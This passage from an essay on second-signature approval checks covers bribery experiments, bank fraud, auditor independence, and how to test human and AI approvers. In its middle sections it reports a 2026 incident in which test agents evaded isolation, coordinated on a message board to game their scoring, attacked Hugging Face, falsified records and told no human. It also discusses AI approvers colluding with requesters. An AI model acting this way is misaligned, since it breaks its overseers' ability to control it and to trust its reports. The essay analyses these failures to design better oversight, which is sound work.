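A large reward also creates an incentive for collusion that the model leaves out. The requester and approver could stage a bad invoice for the approver to "discover" and split the $16,000 reward, unless the requester would lose more than his share by getting caught. This cannot happen in Tirole's set-up because the worker does not control the conditions that the supervisor reports on.

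### A game in which a second official increased corruption

Organizations hope a second official makes bribery harder, since a briber then has to win over two people. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich.

In each round, a briber had 12 units of money and could send any number of them, b, to an official. The experimenter tripled the amount, on the theory that money means more to a poor official than to a wealthy firm. The official then had three options:

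- She could reject the transfer. She kept b, and the remaining 2b went to the public.
- She could keep the full 3b and do nothing in return. The public lost 4 units.
- She could keep 3b and return the favor, which cost her 4 units. The briber gained 16 units and the public lost 24.

The "public" was four other participants in the room in six of the eight sessions, and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in the other two. The instructions used neutral language that gave no hint of the subject.

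If the briber transferred 5 units and the official did a favor in return, both finished the round with 23 units instead of 12, while the public lost 24. But the briber had to trust the official. An official who cared only about her own money would keep the transfer and do nothing, at least in the last of the ten rounds. Working backwards from that round, a purely selfish briber would never send anything.

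When two officials decided together, they first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for one minute before a final vote. If that vote was also split, the honest option applied, so either official could block a corrupt deal at every stage.

| Arrangement | Corrupt deals completed | Average transfer (out of 12) |
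|---|---|---|
| One official, same briber every round | 25% | 3.2 |
| One official, two bribers who alternate | 25% | 3.2 |
| Two officials, each paid the full tripled amount | 47% | 3.6 |
| Two officials who split the tripled amount and the cost | 42% | 4.2 |

The third arrangement gave each official the same incentives as an official working alone, so money per person cannot explain the jump from 25% to 47%. Splitting the bribe discouraged the officials somewhat, and bribers seem to have anticipated this by sending more, but corruption was still far more common than with one official.

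If the two officials had voted independently and each had been as corruptible as a single official, requiring both to agree could only have lowered the 25%. Larger transfers explain at most a small part of the increase. In Schikora's statistical model, a transfer of 8 units led to a corrupt deal 56% of the time with one official and 72% with two on full pay. A transfer of 2 units led to a corrupt deal 15% of the time with one official and 9% with two. Pairs punished stingy bribers and rewarded generous ones, which is profitable if more rounds follow.

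#### How the honest votes disappeared

In the voting records, the extra corruption came from deals in which the two officials first disagreed about returning the favor. With full pay, their first votes differed in 32% of deals, and 73% of those ended in corruption even though the official who was against it could have blocked it. With split pay, the first votes differed in 39% of deals, and 53% of those ended in corruption.

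If every initial disagreement had ended in a refusal, corrupt deals would have made up 24% of the total with full pay and 22% with split pay, about the same as with a single official. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from officials who first voted against the deal and then gave way.

The first votes also favored the corrupt deal more often than the decisions of officials who worked alone, at about 40% compared with 25%. Partners stayed together for ten rounds, so earlier discussions may have changed their first votes in later rounds. People may also have voted more freely for the profitable option because they knew a partner could still stop it.

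Of the 28 pairs, 22 exchanged messages, and Schikora sorted the messages into 132 statements. About 56% were arguments for a strategy to make more money, typically that the briber would stop paying if the pair didn't cooperate. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and more than half of those also included an argument about profit. When someone raised the harm, that person or their partner followed with an argument for profit in more than three-quarters of cases, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

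#### What kind of approvers these were

The officials differed from ordinary approvers in ways that probably made corruption easier. The briber always paid both of them, whereas a real requester might have to approach a colleague who has taken nothing and could report the offer. Nobody could discover the deal and punish the officials afterwards, because a fixed cost of 4 units stood in for that risk. With only 64 independent groups, the exact percentages are uncertain.

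The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of sharing the decision from the effect of discussing it. If discussion makes people more corrupt, an organization could have two approvers vote without talking, and a single "no" would then count. If people become more corrupt simply because someone else is also responsible, separate voting would help less. The voting records suggest that the cause is discussion, or at least seeing the partner's vote, but the high share of corrupt first votes means that shared responsibility remains a possible explanation.

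### Two people on the paying side

A later experiment, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), had a different result when it applied the four-eyes rule to the briber instead of the official. The rule had no effect when people played a single round, but it led to fewer bribes when they played repeatedly.

Repetition cannot explain the contrast between the two studies, because Schikora's participants also played repeatedly, and the rule increased corruption there. The more obvious difference is that Schikora's study required two officials to agree, while the other required two bribers to agree. The officials had already received the money when they decided what to do, and returning the favor kept more of it coming. The bribers had to decide whether to give up money in the hope that someone else would keep an unenforceable promise. Talking it over may well make officials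 bolder and bribers more careful, but this is a guess. The studies also measured different things, completed corrupt deals in one and bribes in the other.

The two results are compatible. Requiring a second signature may discourage staff from paying bribes out of the organization's funds, but it may not discourage them from taking bribes to approve permits or loans. Neither experiment supports the general claim that two people are harder to corrupt than one.

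### When the second signature is part of the scheme

Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank, told India's stock exchanges in February 2018 that it had found about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions at one Mumbai branch. They involved letters of undertaking, which are guarantees on which other banks lend to importers. In a complaint to federal investigators, the bank alleged that two employees had issued such letters without the required approvals for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi. It alleged that they sent the letters over SWIFT, the messaging network between banks, and did not record them in the bank's own accounting system.

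That is the bank's allegation, and Modi has denied wrongdoing. In 2021 a London judge considering India's extradition request found that Modi had a case to answer, but an extradition court does not decide guilt.

If the bank's version of events is right, the maker-checker rule failed because the people who were supposed to check each other worked together. A third employee at the same branch would have helped only if that person had stayed out of the scheme. Comparing outgoing messages with the accounts would have revealed any guarantee that had no matching entry, even if everyone at the branch was dishonest. The messaging and accounting systems were not connected at the time, and India's central bank later told banks to connect them.

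### Auditors whom the audited companies choose

A bribe can be legal and even open. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer. In the earlier formula, the side payment was next year's contract, which kept nearly all its value because nobody had to disguise it.

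Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants in a two-year experiment. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

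Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

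The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment reduced what the plant could offer the auditor, which corresponds to a lower λT. The repeat measurements raised the chance of detection, q. A company that wants to copy the result may need both. The experiment does not show that strictly auditing the auditors is enough if the plants still choose them.

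The Gujarat evidence is stronger than the laboratory games in one respect, because the auditors were professionals doing their normal work with real money at stake. The arrangement also resembles dual sign-off, in that the plant asks for a clean report, the auditor decides whether to sign, and the regulator relies on the signature.

### What AI agents would need in place of a bribe

Several of the usual routes to collusion are weaker for AI agents, because they have no bank accounts or careers, and an agent that starts each review in a fresh session cannot expect a favor in return. But the formula for bribes assumes that the approver does not care whether the requester succeeds unless someone pays her to, and that may be false for agents.

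Suppose the approver values the requester's success at a share s of its worth to the requester. Concealment then brings her sT without any side payment, so she needs a reward of at least sT to report honestly. If s is 1, the reward has to match T. In the invoice example, the required reward rises from $30,000 to $50,000, and there is no transfer for an auditor to find.

A developer could create this situation without noticing. Suppose a team of agents trains on a score that gives every member 10 points when the team's result enters the record, and gives the approver 2 points for each justified refusal. An approver that learns to maximize its points will pass a bad result that nobody else would catch, because refusing forfeits 10 points and earns only 2. If its score instead depends only on whether its verdicts turn out to be right, s is zero, but the developer then needs another way to find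 out which verdicts were right.

When requester and approver collude, they share an interest that the organization does not have, which makes it dangerous for the approver to sign unread. This differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, where shared interests made signing unread fairly safe.

Two agents with the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, could also collude without communicating. If a model is inclined to stretch a result as requester, a copy of it may be inclined to excuse the same stretch as approver. Blocking communication between them would not prevent this. Random assignment, which worked in Gujarat, would do little either, because every auditor in the pool would be a copy of the same model. But if a model reliably refuses to pass bad results, its copies will too.

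### 1,200 agents on a message board

An incident in July 2026 is evidence that AI agents will work together unasked. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, set up a message board, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 agents that took part in the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the attack was both a security incident and days of sustained, coordinated work by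 agents acting on their own.

Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They worked together to find a way to make the automatic scoring system pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in.

#### Why they joined

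METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
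| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, or returning a favor | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are right, nearly all the agents had a selfish reason to join, because they thought it would help them pass their own task, and that is enough for collusion out of a common interest.

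Agents volunteered for several of the group's experiments even though these were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Other agents sought out and recruited those with little computing budget left, sometimes pressing them hard. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours, another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had little left to lose and could help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have agreed. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

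The pressure resembles that in Schikora's game, where a person with doubts heard a practical argument from their partner. Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One decided to stay out, but more often the doubts had no effect. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

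#### Vetoes among the agents

The agents on the board invented their own approval rules. They named an "owner" for a shared resource, announced what they planned to do, and gave others a chance to veto it. Later, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who sent them.

These rules failed in familiar ways. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another seems to have acted on a signed authorization without verifying the signature.

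But one veto worked. An agent that had gained access to someone else's e-mail credentials considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the message as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get access, and the first agent obeyed. Both were using computers that the group had broken into, and METR thinks the second probably took part in the attack as well. So an agent that cooperates with its peers in one forbidden action may still refuse to approve another.

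#### Nobody told a human

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert people to what the other agents were doing. It found between three and six that considered doing so and none that did. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there, in one case calling for urgent containment of an exposed key.

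This silence is the closest the incident comes to an approver covering for a requester, but the resemblance is weak. Nobody had appointed these agents to watch each other, and failing to report a problem is different from signing a false report. An agent with clear instructions to check and an easy way to object might behave quite differently.

### Why helping peers is different from approving their requests

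To show that an AI approver colludes, a study would have to show that the approver recognized the problem, approved the request anyway, and would have refused the same request from an unrelated agent. The Hugging Face incident shows none of these because there was no approver. All the agents were in the requester's position, with their own tasks to pass.

The agents on the board also shared a goal that an approver would not normally have, because each of them gained if the group found a way to fool the scoring system. An approver whose instructions and training reward correct verdicts gains nothing when a requester's bad result gets through. It might still go easy on another AI, but how hard the agents on the board worked together is weak evidence of whether it would.

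METR analyzed only agents that had taken part in the message board, a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Many agents may never have found the board. The finding that more than 90% joined the attack therefore applies to agents that were already cooperating, often because their tasks were impossible. It is weak evidence of how an agent with an ordinary task would treat a colleague's request.

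The incident still weakens two assumptions about AI approvers. One is that agents will stay independent if nobody tells them to cooperate. These agents started cooperating within hours, and newcomers often joined a team with little thought about whether it would help their own task. The other is that a requester's records are neutral evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the cases that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scoring system, not people. An approver who relied on those records would, like Kerviel's controllers, have been using evidence that the requester had falsified.

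The investigation itself depended on a second check by AI. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the test under investigation. METR says its AI analysts were often unreliable and missed some of the falsified records, which it attributes mostly to the complexity of the material. It also acknowledges that it would have been hard to tell if the model had misled the investigators.

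## How to test and strengthen a second check

METR could not easily tell whether its AI analysts had misled it. Most organizations know as little about their approvers, although their records look reassuring. *Approval workflows*, an Australian government guide to preventing fraud, lists twelve ways to test whether an approval system is effective. Most check whether staff know the rules, whether the right person approved each request, or whether anyone can bypass the system. Only the last two, reading reconciliation reports and reviewing past fraud cases, would be likely to expose an approver who looked at a bad request and passed it. The Sydney hospital's double checks might have passed most of the other ten.

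Counting how often requester and approver agree is no better. An approver who copies every answer agrees 100% of the time.

### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026), Afrin and Shihab proved that no statistical method can separate a bias shared by every judge from a real difference in quality using the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge on a panel of AI models gives a long answer 8 points and a short one 6. The long answer may really be better by two points. Or both may be worth 7, with every judge adding a point for length and deducting one for brevity. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can tell the cases apart.

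The general proof is almost as short. Write judge j's score for an answer as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is the judge's constant leniency and eⱼ is the judge's error on this answer. Now take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Then

rⱼ = (q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h).

If the true quality were q + h instead of q, and each judge's error were eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ, every score would be the same. Comparing scores therefore can't reveal an error that all the judges share. To detect it, an organization needs an anchor, meaning evidence about quality that does not come from the judges, or an extra assumption. The consistency floor, for example, assumes that exactly one statement in each pair is true.

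Disagreement can even point in the wrong direction. If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an unrelated individual part u, then for J judges

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Suppose four judges have a shared error with variance Var(c) = 4 and individual errors with variance Var(u) = 1. Their average has an error variance of 4.25, and their disagreement is 0.75. Four other judges with no shared error and Var(u) = 4 have an average with an error variance of only 1, but their disagreement is 3. The second panel is much more accurate, although its greater disagreement makes it look much less reliable.

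A shared error does more damage when the requester can try several versions and submit the one the panel likes best. Afrin and Shihab show that, averaged over many such searches, the panel overrates the best-scoring of K versions by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of its average error. The limit is 2.0 standard deviations for eight versions and 3.0 for 100. It assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, and it excludes any leniency the panel applies equally to every version. Adding judges reduces the standard deviation, but not below that of the error they share.

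An anchor can also be wrong. If the anchor is another AI judge that overrates an answer by two points, every member of the panel will seem to have underrated it by two, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two anchors whose errors are unrelated, preferably two different kinds of anchor, such as an exact test and a separate judge. When they compared two judges from different model families as anchors, the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one judge must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended questions.

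Using cases with known answers avoids this difficulty. Arbuzov recommends having AI judges score such cases repeatedly. The variation in a judge's scores for the same case shows its random noise, and the gap between its average score and the known answer shows its bias. Comparing these gaps across several judges shows which biases they share.

### Planting errors

Airports have tested security officers with planted errors for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. Usually 1–4% of bags get a test image. The officer learns immediately whether the item was a test and, if it was, looks at the bag again without it.

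In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 officers at a European airport took over four years. Officers who caught more planted images also caught more of the real weapons and dummy bombs that people tried to smuggle through in almost 1,200 covert tests. An earlier study had found a modest correlation between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

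The images have to be hard enough to distinguish officers reliably. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared officers' scores on odd and even days. For cabin baggage, where nearly all officers caught nearly all the threats, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. For checked baggage, which used more difficult images, it was 0.70 after one month.

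Planted errors alone don't measure false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch them all. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend also planting harmless bags, though this was possible only for checked baggage. When the machine had planted nothing, individual officers' alarm rates ranged from 0% to 19%. For an AI approver, the equivalent of a harmless bag would be a sound request that looks suspicious, such as one to drop a run after a genuine hardware fault.

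Planting errors makes them less rare, which probably makes approvers more alert. People look directly at more objects in each image when targets are more common, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. That helps, but the miss rate measured with planting will then underestimate the miss rate without it. Approvers may also learn to recognize the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers rated planted images and considered about a third of them unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. An AI approver might notice a clumsy planted error even more easily, and examine that request with unusual care.

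An organization also needs a reliable way to withdraw the errors it plants to test approvers. Otherwise, a false research result that an approver passes could enter the record and mislead other agents.

#### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose an approver misses 20% of planted errors. How precisely this measures the true miss rate depends on the number planted:

| Errors planted | Errors missed | 95% confidence interval for the miss rate |
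|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

Ten planted errors are almost useless for testing an approver, but 100 are enough to tell a fair approver from a terrible one. An approver would have to catch 59 planted errors without missing any to show, with 95% confidence, that their miss rate is below 5%. A human approver who handles 60 requests a day, 3% of them planted errors, would take about 56 working days to see 100 planted errors. An AI approver can go through 100 in an afternoon.

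Buser and colleagues also arrive at about 100 planted images per officer, but their purpose was to tell good officers from bad ones. With that many images, the reliability of the scores reached 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. This held only if officers caught fewer than 90% of the images on average. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, 0.9 would take about 390 images.

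#### Measuring the error correlation

Testing whether a requester and an approver share blind spots requires both to judge the same cases separately, using cases with known answers. Planted errors don't reveal shared blind spots, because the requester didn't make those errors.

Suppose two agents each judge 400 past research claims that later experiments settled. The requester is wrong on 80 (20%), the approver on 60 (15%), and both on 30 (7.5%). The error correlation is

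ρ = (0.075 − 0.20 × 0.15) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.045 / 0.143 ≈ 0.32,

with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.43. The approver would miss 30 of the requester's 80 errors, or 37.5%, which is two and a half times its overall error rate. This miss rate is the more useful number for dual sign-off, but it rests on only 80 cases, so its interval runs from 27% to 49%. If the requester erred on only 5% of claims, the agents would need 1,600 claims to produce as many errors.

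A formal guarantee takes far more data than an estimate. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on how badly a panel can mislead someone who picks the answer the panel rated best. With their 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

### Redoing a sample and waiting for outcomes

People can plant only errors they have thought of. Redoing a random sample of real requests in depth can also expose errors nobody expected, provided whoever redoes the work does not rely on the same script or mistaken belief.

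The sample should include refused requests as well as approved ones. Suppose an approver passes 900 of 1,000 requests and refuses 100. An expert redoes 100 of the approved requests and finds five wrong, which suggests about 45 wrong approvals in total. The expert also redoes all 100 refused requests and finds that 60 were really wrong. The estimated miss rate is then

45 / (45 + 60) = 43%.

The approver also refused 40 of about 895 good requests, or 4.5%. Five errors in a sample of 100 approved requests is consistent with a true error rate of 1.6% to 11.3%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 20% to 63%. Redoing work is still the best way to find out what kinds of errors get through, but when errors are rare, measuring the miss rate precisely requires redoing a large number of requests.

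Following up decisions later takes less work if errors come to light by themselves. An unpaid supplier will complain, and a wrong research result may fail when other agents build on it. The drawback is the delay. Refused requests usually have no outcome to follow up, and an error that everyone shares may never come to light. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the approver could have seen it coming. For example, when doctors find a cancer between two rounds of breast screening, the earlier mammogram looked highly suspicious in only about 20–30% of cases, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

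### Changing what the approver sees and does

If the measured miss rate is too high, the organization can change the check. The easiest change is to withhold the requester's conclusion from the approver. In the deception example, the approver would receive both models' answers without learning which model had the new training or what the requester found. It would grade the answers before comparing results. This removes priming, though the inspection experiments give only modest support for the benefit. Withholding the conclusion doesn't help when both parties hold the same false belief, as at Citibank. The approver also has to repeat much of the work and cannot criticize an argument it has not seen. A sensible compromise is for the approver to record a verdict, then read the requester's reasoning and record any change of mind.

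An approver who writes its own script to recompute the result from raw data can find mistakes in the requester's calculations. In the deception example, this means grading the 800 original answers with new code, which is little work for an AI agent, whereas retraining both models could be expensive. Raw data help only if the requester could not select or alter them, so the logs should come straight from the system that produced them. Two separately written scripts will often differ for trivial reasons, such as how they treat blank answers, and someone has to separate these differences from those that point to mistakes. Separately written programs can also fail on the same cases, as those written by Knight and Leveson's students did.

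Giving the two parties different evidence makes it less likely that one bad record misleads both. The requester might work from the table of results and the approver from the hardware logs. But each then sees less and will probably make more mistakes. The false approval formula can be used to work out how much accuracy is worth giving up. With the earlier error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 3.8% of cases. If different evidence lowers the correlation to 0.1 but doubles the approver's error rate to 10%, both are wrong on only 1.9%. The approver's error rate could rise to almost 25% before false approvals returned to 3.8%. Long before that, the approver would refuse so many good requests that people would look for a way around it.

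### AI and radiologists in breast screening

A further option is to combine people with AI. The best evidence on this comes from a Swedish trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Lång and colleagues describe how the AI-supported group worked:

- The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
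- One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
- For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists looked at the images without the marks first, and then with them.
- Radiologists could see the risk score throughout. Their instructions were to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores for more tests, unless the AI was obviously wrong.

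In both groups, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the second reading was not independent. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main results. The numbers of cancers found and readings done come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

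| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The cancers that surfaced later, between screening rounds or within two years, provide a check on the radiologists' readings that doesn't depend on their judgment. The standard group had about 93 of these cancers and 262 found at screening, so its sensitivity was 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%.

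AI support led to more cancers found, no more false alarms, and 44% less reading. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but only about 11 fewer were found there later, and that second difference could easily be chance. Because random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones probably would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

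A radiologist made every decision in this trial, and the AI's scores mainly determined which examinations a second radiologist would also read. In earlier studies, the highest-scoring tenth of examinations had contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening finds, so a second reading of the rest could find few more. The trial also changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effects of the marks, the scores and the instruction.

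An organization could use the same arrangement for research requests, with an AI agent that scores each one and sends the riskiest to a second approver, but success is less certain. The screening system's developers had more than 200,000 examinations for training and testing, with biopsies to confirm the cancers, and nobody has a comparable collection of research decisions with known answers. Dishonest requesters would also try to get a low risk score, a problem that cancer screening doesn't have.

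### What a machine-checked proof settles

The most reliable external checks are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No human reviewer could have read it all. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

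- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
- The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people reported this, and they all obtained the same proof file.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

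Using several checkers guards against a flaw in any one of them, which is also why a warhead has two different switches. Two of the checkers have also been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof, a much stronger guarantee than anyone can give for a human or AI reviewer.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of such checks. One independent checker took 28 minutes and another just over three. Older versions of two checkers declined to give a verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. An approver that cannot judge a request should also decline, and the organization should not count that as approval. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI agent, Claude Code, but this matters little because the verdicts came from the checkers and other people could repeat the checks.

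The computer determines whether the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. An expert can do this easily for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is two lines of code.

The Xena mathematics project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a statement can go wrong. In its version of Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but no proof of it would pass because it is false: Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Of 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did,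 but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked all the crucial ones. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

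Most research requests have a similar gap. In the deception example, one question about the statement is whether the grader's count measures deception. An approver should spend its time on that question once a program has confirmed the rest.

### Checking everything lightly or a few things deeply

Suppose 100 requests arrive and an approver has 800 minutes to check them. The approver can spend 8 minutes on each, or pick 20 at random and spend 40 minutes on each. As before, a 40-minute check catches 80% of errors. Suppose an 8-minute check catches 30% of honest mistakes, many of which are easy to spot, but only 2% of the errors that a dishonest requester has carefully hidden.

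The light check catches 30% of honest mistakes, while the deep check catches 16%, as in the example of the 60 requests. But the deep check also catches 16% of hidden errors, and the light check catches only 2% of those.

The difference matters even more for deterrence. Let d be the chance of detection, G what a dishonest requester gains if the request goes through, and F the penalty if it doesn't. Cheating pays on average if (1 − d)G is greater than dF, so to deter it the penalty has to be at least

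F = G(1 − d)/d.

| Method | Honest mistakes caught | Hidden errors caught | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light check of all 100 | 30% | 2% | 49 times the gain |
| Deep check of 20 at random | 16% | 16% | 5.3 times the gain |
| Both | 41% | 18% | 4.7 times the gain |

The checks in the last row would take one person 1,600 minutes. But an AI agent could do the light check cheaply, which leaves the person's 800 minutes for the deep one. The figures assume that the deep check is as good at catching the errors the agent missed as it is at catching others.

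The random choice has to come after the requester submits the work, or a dishonest requester will behave well only on the 20 requests chosen for the deep check. The deep check also shows how often the light check passes something wrong, which the light check can't show on its own.

Deterrence works only if the requester cares about the penalty. An AI agent that starts every task in a fresh session won't remember that someone caught it last week. A developer could lower an agent's score in training each time a deep check finds a hidden error, but this might teach the agent to hide errors better rather than avoid them. For agents, random deep checks are probably more useful for learning about the errors that get through than for deterrence.

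Relying on random checks alone also means that 80 of the 100 requests take effect unread. That may be acceptable for a result that someone can later retract, but payments to unknown accounts and training runs that cost millions need to be checked every time before they go ahead.
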